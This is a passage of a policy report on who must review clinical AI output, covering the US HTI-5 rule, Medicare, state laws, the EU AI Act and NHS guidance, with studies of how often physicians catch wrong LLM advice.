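On December 29, 2025, the department proposed to remove the model card requirements as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulatory rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The proposal as a whole drew more than 6,400 public comments. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

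ONC's final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still repeals the model cards. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) confirms that the rule removes both the source attributes and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements remain in the regulations until the change takes effect on December 28, 2026.

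ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the compliance burden discouraged investment. It also argued that responsibility for algorithm safety lies with FDA and with federal nondiscrimination rules. The department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure includes savings from many changes unrelated to AI.

The claim that clinicians seldom read these descriptions is plausible, because a doctor choosing a treatment has little reason to read about a training dataset on every shift. But the evidence is limited and comes largely from developers, who bore the cost of the requirement. If the claim is right, it also raises a problem for FDA's test, which relies partly on similar descriptions of data and validation. Clinicians may seldom read those either, even if the descriptions make the software legally reviewable.

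Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside but argues that clinicians were never the main readers. Hospital committees could use the information to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare its performance with what the developer promised. Some public commenters made the same point. This is a strong objection to the repeal, because a committee can spend an afternoon checking whether a tool's training data included patients like the hospital's own, and every doctor who later uses the tool benefits from the answer.

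ONC's reliance on FDA also leaves a gap. Software that meets the four criteria is not a device, so FDA does not review it before sale. The developer still has a reason to explain the software, because it must meet the fourth criterion, but the guidance on that explanation is only a recommendation. For many tools inside the health record, the nondiscrimination rule is the only remaining federal minimum, according to Nonalgorithmic.

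Under the repeal, developers can still provide the information, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts. That may work for a large hospital system with lawyers and data scientists, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to taking on the work of vetting AI. They are unlikely to get lower prices in return, since ONC assumes in its own analysis that developers will put the savings into new technology.

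Labels also have limits that better enforcement would not have removed. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helped decide whether to approve treatment requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A description of the training data would probably not have revealed that difference, which was found because someone had recorded the reviewers' decisions.

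ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, which the department could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether that rule would include new disclosure requirements.

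## Who must sign or approve: hospital rules, state laws, the EU and the UK

The duty to check an AI output comes from Medicare's conditions for hospitals, state laws, the European Union's AI Act and, in England, guidance from the National Health Service (NHS). FDA's criteria don't include it. Most of these rules make one person responsible for the finished record. They rarely call for a second person, and none sets a minimum detection rate.

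### Medicare's rule on signing the record

Nearly all US hospitals treat Medicare patients, so they must meet federal "conditions of participation". Under the condition on medical records, section 482.24 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service must authenticate (sign by hand or electronically) the entry about it. Each entry must also be legible, complete, dated and timed. The practitioner who gave an order, or another practitioner who is responsible for the patient and has the authority to sign, must promptly authenticate it.

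These rules predate LLMs and apply to an entry no matter who or what drafted it. They require a responsible person to sign, so software can't. The junior doctor who signs Mrs Dunn's discharge summary is therefore as responsible for it as if they had written it themselves.

*A-0454*, part of Medicare's instructions to hospital inspectors, has them check a sample of records for signatures, dates and completeness. A complete record contains enough information to support the diagnosis, justify the treatment and help the next provider continue the patient's care. An inspector could in principle fault Mrs Dunn's summary for not mentioning that ibuprofen was stopped, but would have to compare the summary with the chart to notice, as the junior doctor should have done. The signature shows who approved the summary and when, but not whether that person opened the chart.

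Medicare's guidance to inspectors also bars doctors from authenticating an entry they cannot yet see, and bars hospitals from treating a doctor's failure to object within a set time as approval. The guidance was written with dictated notes in mind, but the same reasoning would rule out an AI draft that becomes final unless a doctor rejects it within 24 hours. Authors are also expected to take a specific action to verify that an entry is accurate. This is close to a duty to check, although in most record systems that action is a click.

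If a doctor delegates writing a discharge summary to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, then under Medicare's guidance the writer should sign it and the responsible doctor should co-sign to verify the content. This is maker-checker review by two people. If the hospital has an LLM write the draft instead, only the doctor needs to sign, so the hospital loses a human reader without breaking the rule.

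### Medicare's rule on discharge planning

A second condition covers the discharge plan, which is broader than the summary and includes the care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 482.43 Condition of participation* (2020) requires an effective planning process that focuses on the patient's goals and treatment preferences. Medicare revised this condition in 2019, before hospitals had LLMs to draft such plans.

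A registered nurse, social worker or other qualified person must develop the plan or supervise its development. "Supervise" is a looser requirement than "authenticate". An agent could assemble Mrs Dunn's plan from her record while a nurse oversees the work, and the condition does not say the nurse must approve each part. The officials who wrote it presumably had human assistants in mind, and it is unclear how closely a nurse must watch software to count as supervising it.

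The condition is stricter about content. When a patient leaves, the hospital must send all necessary medical information to the practitioners responsible for follow-up care. The instruction to stop ibuprofen is plainly necessary for a patient on an anticoagulant, so a summary without it could breach the discharge rule even with a valid signature, date and time.

Hospitals must also regularly assess their discharge planning by reviewing a representative sample of plans, including those for patients readmitted within 30 days. This review takes place after release. If Mrs Dunn were readmitted with a bleed in the third week, her plan would be in a group the sample must include. Readmissions are a sensible place to look for omissions because the harm has already drawn attention to the case. But the rule does not require reviewers to compare an AI draft with the signed version. They would need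 that comparison to learn whether the error came from the software and how often doctors catch such errors.

### State laws on AI-generated records

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on treatment. They may do so if they act within the scope of their license, no other law prohibits the use, and they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients about the AI.

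The bill was stricter as introduced in the Texas Legislature. It covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to review the information "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before entering it in the record. The enacted version still requires a Texas doctor to review the records, but it refers to the board's standards instead of stating accuracy as the aim. The statute itself no longer requires the review to happen before the information is entered in the record.

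The narrower scope also leaves it unclear whether the review duty covers discharge summaries, because the duty is a condition for using AI diagnostically. If a hospital's software only turns existing notes into a summary, its doctors could argue that the duty does not apply because they are not using AI for diagnosis. That argument is much weaker if the same product also suggests follow-up tests. Medicare's signature rule covers the summary either way.

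The statute does not require any proof of review, such as a log or a note of what the doctor changed, so it would be hard to show that a doctor signed without reading. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the statute also does not specify how practitioners should tell patients. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and licensing agencies can discipline anyone who violates the law three or more times.

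Other states have chosen narrower rules:

- Illinois passed a law in 2025 on AI in psychotherapy. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. This is a true approval rule, but it covers only one kind of care.
- California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer on messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them. The disclaimer is unnecessary if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

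California's exemption gives clinics a reason to review messages, since few want to tell patients that a machine wrote their results. It could also encourage cursory review, because a clinic can drop the disclaimer once a nurse has read the message, even if only quickly. Patients then lose the warning that might have made them question an odd instruction.

The American Medical Association's *State legislative update* describes many 2025 state bills on disclosing AI use to patients, including a second Texas law, H.B. 149. Patients learn that software was used in their care, but disclosure does not make anyone else responsible for checking it. Utah, by contrast, has approved pilots that relax physician review of AI prescriptions in stages. Several states also restrict insurers' use of AI to deny coverage.

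### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The rules divide duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, such as the hospital that uses it. They also cover a provider from outside the EU if it sells its system there.

Article 14 concerns design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

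- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a modest goal. A provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual or a warning on the screen. Article 14 does not require the provider to show that clinicians who saw the warning caught more errors. FDA's fourth criterion is similar in this respect, because both concern what the user is able to do.

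Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital finds a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, where it controls them, for at least six months. Those logs may show what the software did and when, but not necessarily whether a doctor compared its output with the chart.

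Article 26 covers most of Van de Sande and colleagues' conditions for meaningful oversight but does not mention time. The word "support" might include time, but the article also lets the hospital decide how to organize its own resources, including how many drafts each doctor must sign.

Neither article requires a person to approve every output before it takes effect. For some systems, the provider could design oversight so that a clinician watches for problems and steps in when needed. The AI Act therefore does not by itself require maker-checker review of clinical AI, though device rules, national law or a hospital's own policy may.

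### Which clinical systems are high-risk, and from when

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. These laws include the medical device regulation. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 ended doubts about whether AI devices would have to meet the AI Act as well as the device rules.

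Under the device regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment. Mrs Dunn's diagnosis tool would therefore very likely be high-risk. A tool that only drafts her discharge summary might not be a medical device, and Articles 14 and 26 would then probably not apply to it. Emergency triage systems are also high-risk because they appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

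MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the trade group wanted a single set of rules instead, with the AI requirements built into the device regulations. Industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not. Makers of diagnosis tools already have to analyze risks and test usability under device law, so the complaint about duplication has some basis.

The law behind this agreement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It partly addresses the complaint by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product laws already give equivalent protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws. The rules for hospitals could therefore change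 before they apply.

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, and left the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026, unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). However, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for systems in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market also have a grace period.

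In December 2026, an EU hospital has no duty under Article 26 to assign a trained overseer to its diagnosis software. Article 4, which covers staff training, does apply, but the Omnibus weakened it. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on organizations, particularly small ones. A hospital can probably now defend an optional course more easily, even if the doctors who sign the most drafts never take it.

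### The two-person rule that does not cover clinical AI

Article 14(5) is the only provision of the AI Act that explicitly requires two human checkers. No one may act on an identification by certain systems until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

The rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. Diagnoses, discharge summaries and referrals fall outside it, but it might apply to a hospital that used cameras to identify a confused patient who had wandered off. A palm scan that only confirms a patient is who she claims to be would not count, because the Act treats this as verification.

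The biometric rule is similar in structure to banking's version. It requires approval before action, and the system's logs must identify the people who verified the result. One of the two verifiers may be the person operating the system. The Act's stated reason is that a false match can have serious consequences for the person identified.

A missed blood clot has serious consequences too, which is an argument for the same two-person rule in medicine, but applying it to every discharge summary would probably produce far more second signatures than independent reviews. A face match is a single yes-or-no question that two people can answer separately in moments, while a discharge summary contains dozens of statements. Westbrook's trial of nurses also gives some reason for caution, because the second check took time and caught fewer extra errors than expected.

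### England's guidance on AI note-taking

NHS guidance on ambient scribes is more direct about checking each output. These tools, also called ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and write a note or letter. Some also use the patient's record to draft discharge summaries.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks organizations to ensure that users review and approve any output before further action. NHS England's companion page on information governance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes the user responsible for the accuracy of what enters the record. The user must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any errors before the notes enter the record.

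This guidance is the clearest of the rules discussed here about who reviews what and when, because it requires the user to review every output before release. It is also the only one that mentions the time a review needs, but it gives no figure and no instructions for hospitals whose doctors lack that time. Because it is guidance, its force comes mainly from professional duties, contracts and the NHS's own management.

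The guidance provides for a second person in one situation, when a scribe has translated a consultation from another language. The notes may then need an additional check by someone who understands that language. This fits NIST's condition for dual authorization, since a doctor who speaks only English cannot tell whether the English note matches what the patient said in Polish.

NHS England suggests ending a letter with a sentence saying that an ambient scribe helped to write it and that the responsible professional has reviewed it. This helps the family doctor who receives the letter, but it is weak evidence of review because a template can add the sentence even if nobody has read the draft.

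The original recording would be better evidence, but the NHS England page says organizations could delete it and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary. Deletion protects privacy, since a consultation may include remarks that nobody needs to keep. It also removes the only source a later reviewer could use to check the note. If Mrs Dunn denied having the conversation about bleeding risk, the hospital would have no recording to check. The guidance allows organizations to keep recordings longer to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy. Keeping a random sample for a few months would be a reasonable compromise.

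Organizations are also supposed to audit clinical notes regularly and to collect monitoring data separately from the manufacturer. The audits could reveal errors that both the software and its users missed, if auditors compare the notes with recordings.

### When summarizing software is a medical device in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 29, 2026) says a scribe that only transcribes or summarizes a consultation is not a medical device. A tool that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record is also not a device, as long as a clinician reviews and edits the draft and the tool is not meant to recommend anything new.

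A tool becomes a device when its intended purpose is medical. In one of MHRA's examples, the tool has a button for "generated insights" that suggests diagnoses. In another, the tool is technically identical to an ordinary scribe, but its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't change a tool's status if the company's sales material makes medical claims. In a third example, the tool suggests diagnoses for a report but gives little or no reasoning, so the doctor has to rely on its output. This is close to FDA's fourth criterion.

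MHRA also describes an agent that counts as a device: it saves its notes to the record without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. Because the example combines several features, it doesn't establish whether an agent that saves unreviewed summaries but orders nothing is also a device. MHRA's definition depends on medical purpose, so such an agent might fall outside device law, even though an unreviewed summary could do as much harm as a wrong test.

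On the same day, NHS England and the MHRA wrote jointly to hospital executives. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), says users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. Boards are to make sure staff know the tools' limits, incident reporting is clear and the organization considers automation bias.

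Many doctors would like MHRA to go further. In the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, Anne Kinderlerer, the college's lead for digital health, warns of gaps in oversight and says a summary that omits relevant information can cause harm far beyond note-taking. Omissions are the weak point of MHRA's approach. The tool falls outside device law partly because it is meant only to restate what is known, but a summary that leaves out the ibuprofen changes what the family doctor knows.

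Even if these tools were classed as medical devices, an outside body would not necessarily examine them. In Britain only devices in class IIa and above need outside examination, and manufacturers largely assess lower-risk ones themselves. Device status would, however, oblige manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, which would help reveal patterns that no single hospital can see. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that England's health safety investigator has opened its own investigation, so the current position may not last.

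### The NHS safety standards

Software that is not a medical device still comes under two NHS safety standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organizations that use it. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that both manufacturers and user organizations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organization will prevent it, and a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe to release.

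The organization that buys the software must study the manufacturer's assessment and then make its own. This is a kind of maker-checker review of the product by two organizations with different interests. It can catch problems that a doctor reviewing one draft cannot, such as a tool regularly leaving stopped medicines out of its summaries.

The safety case can also rely too heavily on the doctor. A hospital might log "draft omits a stopped medicine" as a hazard, write "doctor reviews draft" as the control and mark the risk as acceptable. That rating assumes doctors will catch enough of the omissions, which is a guess unless someone has measured how many they catch, for example by planting omissions in test drafts.

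According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, Parliament has strengthened the general duty on such standards from "have regard to" to "must comply", and since February 2026 the law can also bind software suppliers. For now, though, health bodies need only have regard to the current versions, which date from 2018. This means they must consider the standards but may depart from them for good reason. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported mandatory standards, identified AI as a gap and said the current means of enforcement were insufficient. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026.

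### The rules compared

For ordinary clinical AI outputs, all these rules rely on a responsible signer or overseer. Three provisions involve another checker: Medicare's guidance on delegated discharge summaries, the NHS advice on translated notes and the AI Act's rule on biometric identification. The NHS safety standards also require separate checkers, who examine the product rather than each draft.

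| Rule | Who reviews or signs | What and when | Proof | Separate second checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, section 482.24 | Person responsible for the service | Every record entry; orders promptly | Signature, date and time | No, except a co-signature on delegated discharge summaries |
| Medicare, section 482.43 | Nurse, social worker or other qualified person | Discharge plan, then a sample of past plans | Evaluation in the patient's record | No |
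| Texas S.B. 1188 | Practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis | All records created with AI; no deadline in the statute | None specified | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people whom the hospital assigns | High-risk systems in use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | System logs, kept for at least six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people | Remote biometric identification, before anyone acts on it | Logs that identify both people | Yes, but not for clinical AI |
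| NHS scribe guidance | User of the tool | Every output, before it enters the record | Suggested statement in letters; audits | Only for some translated notes |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Safety officers at the manufacturer and the care organization | The product, before and during use | Hazard log and safety case | Yes, for the product only |

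## Reviewing AI advice on a diagnosis

No rule on signing or oversight sets a minimum rate at which clinicians must catch wrong advice, so evidence on how often they do has to come from experiments. A clinician who uses diagnostic software may form a view of the case before seeing the advice, and may look at the basis for the advice before making a final decision. Researchers have tested each of these steps, nearly always with written cases or images instead of live patients.

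Written cases let researchers plant errors and score every answer against a known diagnosis. But reviewers can't examine the patient to find something the case leaves out. A physician reading Mrs Dunn's case on a screen could not have noticed her swollen calf by examining her.

### Forming a view before or after the advice

People who see an answer first tend to anchor on it, keeping their own judgment too close to it. An obvious precaution is to have clinicians write down a diagnosis before the software shows its own.

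Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. The AI was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with custom instructions, and each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. In one group, physicians saw the AI's opinion before they answered. In the other, they answered using ordinary resources such as Google, gave the AI the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers. The software could also show both groups a table of where the physician and the AI agreed and differed.

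Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used only ordinary resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Asking for the physician's opinion first had no visible benefit and may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

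The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so reconsidering alone may explain some of the rise to 82%.

Anchoring probably did little harm in this trial because the AI's advice was usually good. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group. The team planted no errors, so the trial is a weak test of what happens when the advice is bad. Even so, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of the second-opinion cases after the physician saw the AI's advice, while they rose in 52.

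The physician's diagnoses also influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them beforehand, and in 3% when it had not. The AI had been told to disregard the physician's answers, but its second opinion was still not independent of them. Software could avoid this problem by sending the model only the case and withholding the model's answer until the physician has committed to one.

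Physicians who make their own diagnosis first can still gain a lot from AI advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from the LLM Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior physicians' accuracy rose from 59% to 83% and mid-level physicians' rose from 42% to 69%, though this study too had no group that reconsidered the cases without AI.

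*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked separately at cases in which the AI was wrong. In the study, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Whether the AI or the physician went first made no clear difference to final accuracy. But when the AI went first, more physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when it was wrong. Among those who saw an LLM's explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher. This measure probably exaggerates deference, because it also counts physicians who ignored the AI and gave a different wrong answer.

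Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a version in which the AI then points out other conditions to consider. This would have suited Mrs Dunn's doctor, who needed a prompt to consider a clot more than confirmation of pneumonia. If the AI is usually right, however, committing first may slightly lower average accuracy while offering protection when the AI is wrong.

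The order is also harder to control in a live consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested software that makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient, so the physician has no clear point at which to finish forming their own opinion. This study, too, reported a sign of overreliance.

### When the advice is wrong

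Automation bias was well known in medical imaging before physicians had LLMs. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The same year, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

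In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from relying too much on an LLM. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

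Physicians scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with error-free AI recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages cover all six cases, but ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

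All participants had the training, so the trial shows that 20 hours of it did not prevent automation bias, but not whether it reduced the bias. Physicians with flawed advice did worse than those with good advice, but because the trial had no group without AI, it does not show whether they did worse than physicians with no advice. Errors in half the cases are far more than a hospital would tolerate, and the prevalence effect suggests that clinicians could miss a larger share of them when they are rarer.

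Knowledge of the specialty may protect reviewers from wrong AI advice better than knowledge of AI does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of fourth- and fifth-year residents hardly changed, at 90.7% with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

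The senior residents also trusted the wrong estimates less. Their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while the juniors' fell only from 4 to 3. The study was small and used synthetic cases, but its result resembles Westbrook's finding that only experienced nurses caught more errors with a second checker. The result is a concern for hospitals that rely on junior doctors to review AI output.

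Xu and colleagues' primary care physicians also seemed resistant to wrong suggestions, which barely changed their accuracy. Without AI, however, they put the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few right answers to lose. They also passed over a lot of good advice, putting the right condition first in about 33% of cases with AI when copying it would have given them about 79%. Many did list the AI's answer lower down, and about 60% of their top-three lists contained the right condition.

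A physician who ignores all advice will never be misled by it. Resistance to wrong advice therefore means little unless researchers also measure how often physicians accept correct advice.

### Looking at the basis for the advice

In its fourth criterion, FDA assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation better if they can see its basis. That basis may be an explanation or a set of sources, and its format affects how clinicians use it.

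Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats brought no clear gain.

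When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in about 30% of cases if it came with step-by-step reasoning, but in 63% to 80% if it came in a ranked list of five. The researchers suggest that the list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. A ranked list meets FDA's third criterion more easily than a single answer does, even though radiologists followed wrong diagnoses most often in that format.

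The step-by-step reasoning was less of a safeguard than the headline result suggests. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation (25% to 31%). GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%) or ranked five (65%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the team adjusted for these differences, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in all formats or wrong in all of them.

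Other results on explanations are also discouraging. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians gained least from LLM explanations and most from a bare prediction, though the difference could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. An LLM's explanation comes from the same maker as its answer and may not reflect how the model reached that answer, so relying on it is not independent review.

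A cited guideline comes from outside the model, so it should be a better basis for a check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it cites for its answer. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and then kept or changed their own answer.

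Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians did better with CORA and one did worse. No comparison group reconsidered their answers without CORA, so part of this gain may again come from reconsidering.

The citations helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two physicians saw a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the rest. Reading the sources is worthwhile, but about 7% of the answers that looked supported were wrong.

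### Keeping or changing the decision

An overall accuracy score can hide harm, because a large gain from good advice can offset a smaller loss from bad advice. Chanda and colleagues separated the two with measures from an earlier framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer.
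- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

A physician who always followed the AI would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who never changed an answer would score the reverse. The physicians in this study scored 64.3% (110 of 171) on relative AI reliance and 64.6% (31 of 48) on relative self-reliance. They did not follow CORA blindly, but they failed to correct a wrong answer about a third of the time when CORA gave them the right one, and they abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time when CORA gave them a wrong one.

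Chanda and colleagues' counts also allow a full breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative self-reliance excludes the 44 decisions in which both CORA and the physician's initial answer were wrong. The physician did not go on to find the right answer in any of these. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions in total, and physicians ended up right in 31 of them. The detection rate was therefore about 34%, roughly half the relative self-reliance figure.

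Physicians were much more likely to change their answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's, whether CORA was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched in 93 of 121 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 17 of 50 if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

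The figures for wrong advice are worrying but uncertain. They come from 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians rated the passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was unsure may have been more inclined both to see support and to switch, in which case the citation itself might have had little effect.

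Still, a citation could plausibly mislead in this way, because a passage can discuss the suggested disease without showing that the patient has it.

The conditions also encouraged more careful checking than those on a ward. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue. Chanda and colleagues suggest that future software could warn when its search found little, distinguish passages that prove an answer from those that are only on the same subject, and require a specific check before a physician changes an answer.

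### Accuracy cues and confidence colors

Software can also warn clinicians which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

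One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give physicians realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic-light color. The team calculated this rating by averaging ratings from three LLMs of different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians. The result is promising, partly because the cues don't require a second clinician and could direct a busy doctor's attention to the doubtful cases.

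Both cues appeared together, so the trial can't be used to tell which one helped. The case-specific color seems more likely to have helped, since a general accuracy figure is the same for good and bad advice. The overall score also doesn't separate better rejection of wrong advice from greater trust in right advice. Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance would measure these two effects separately.

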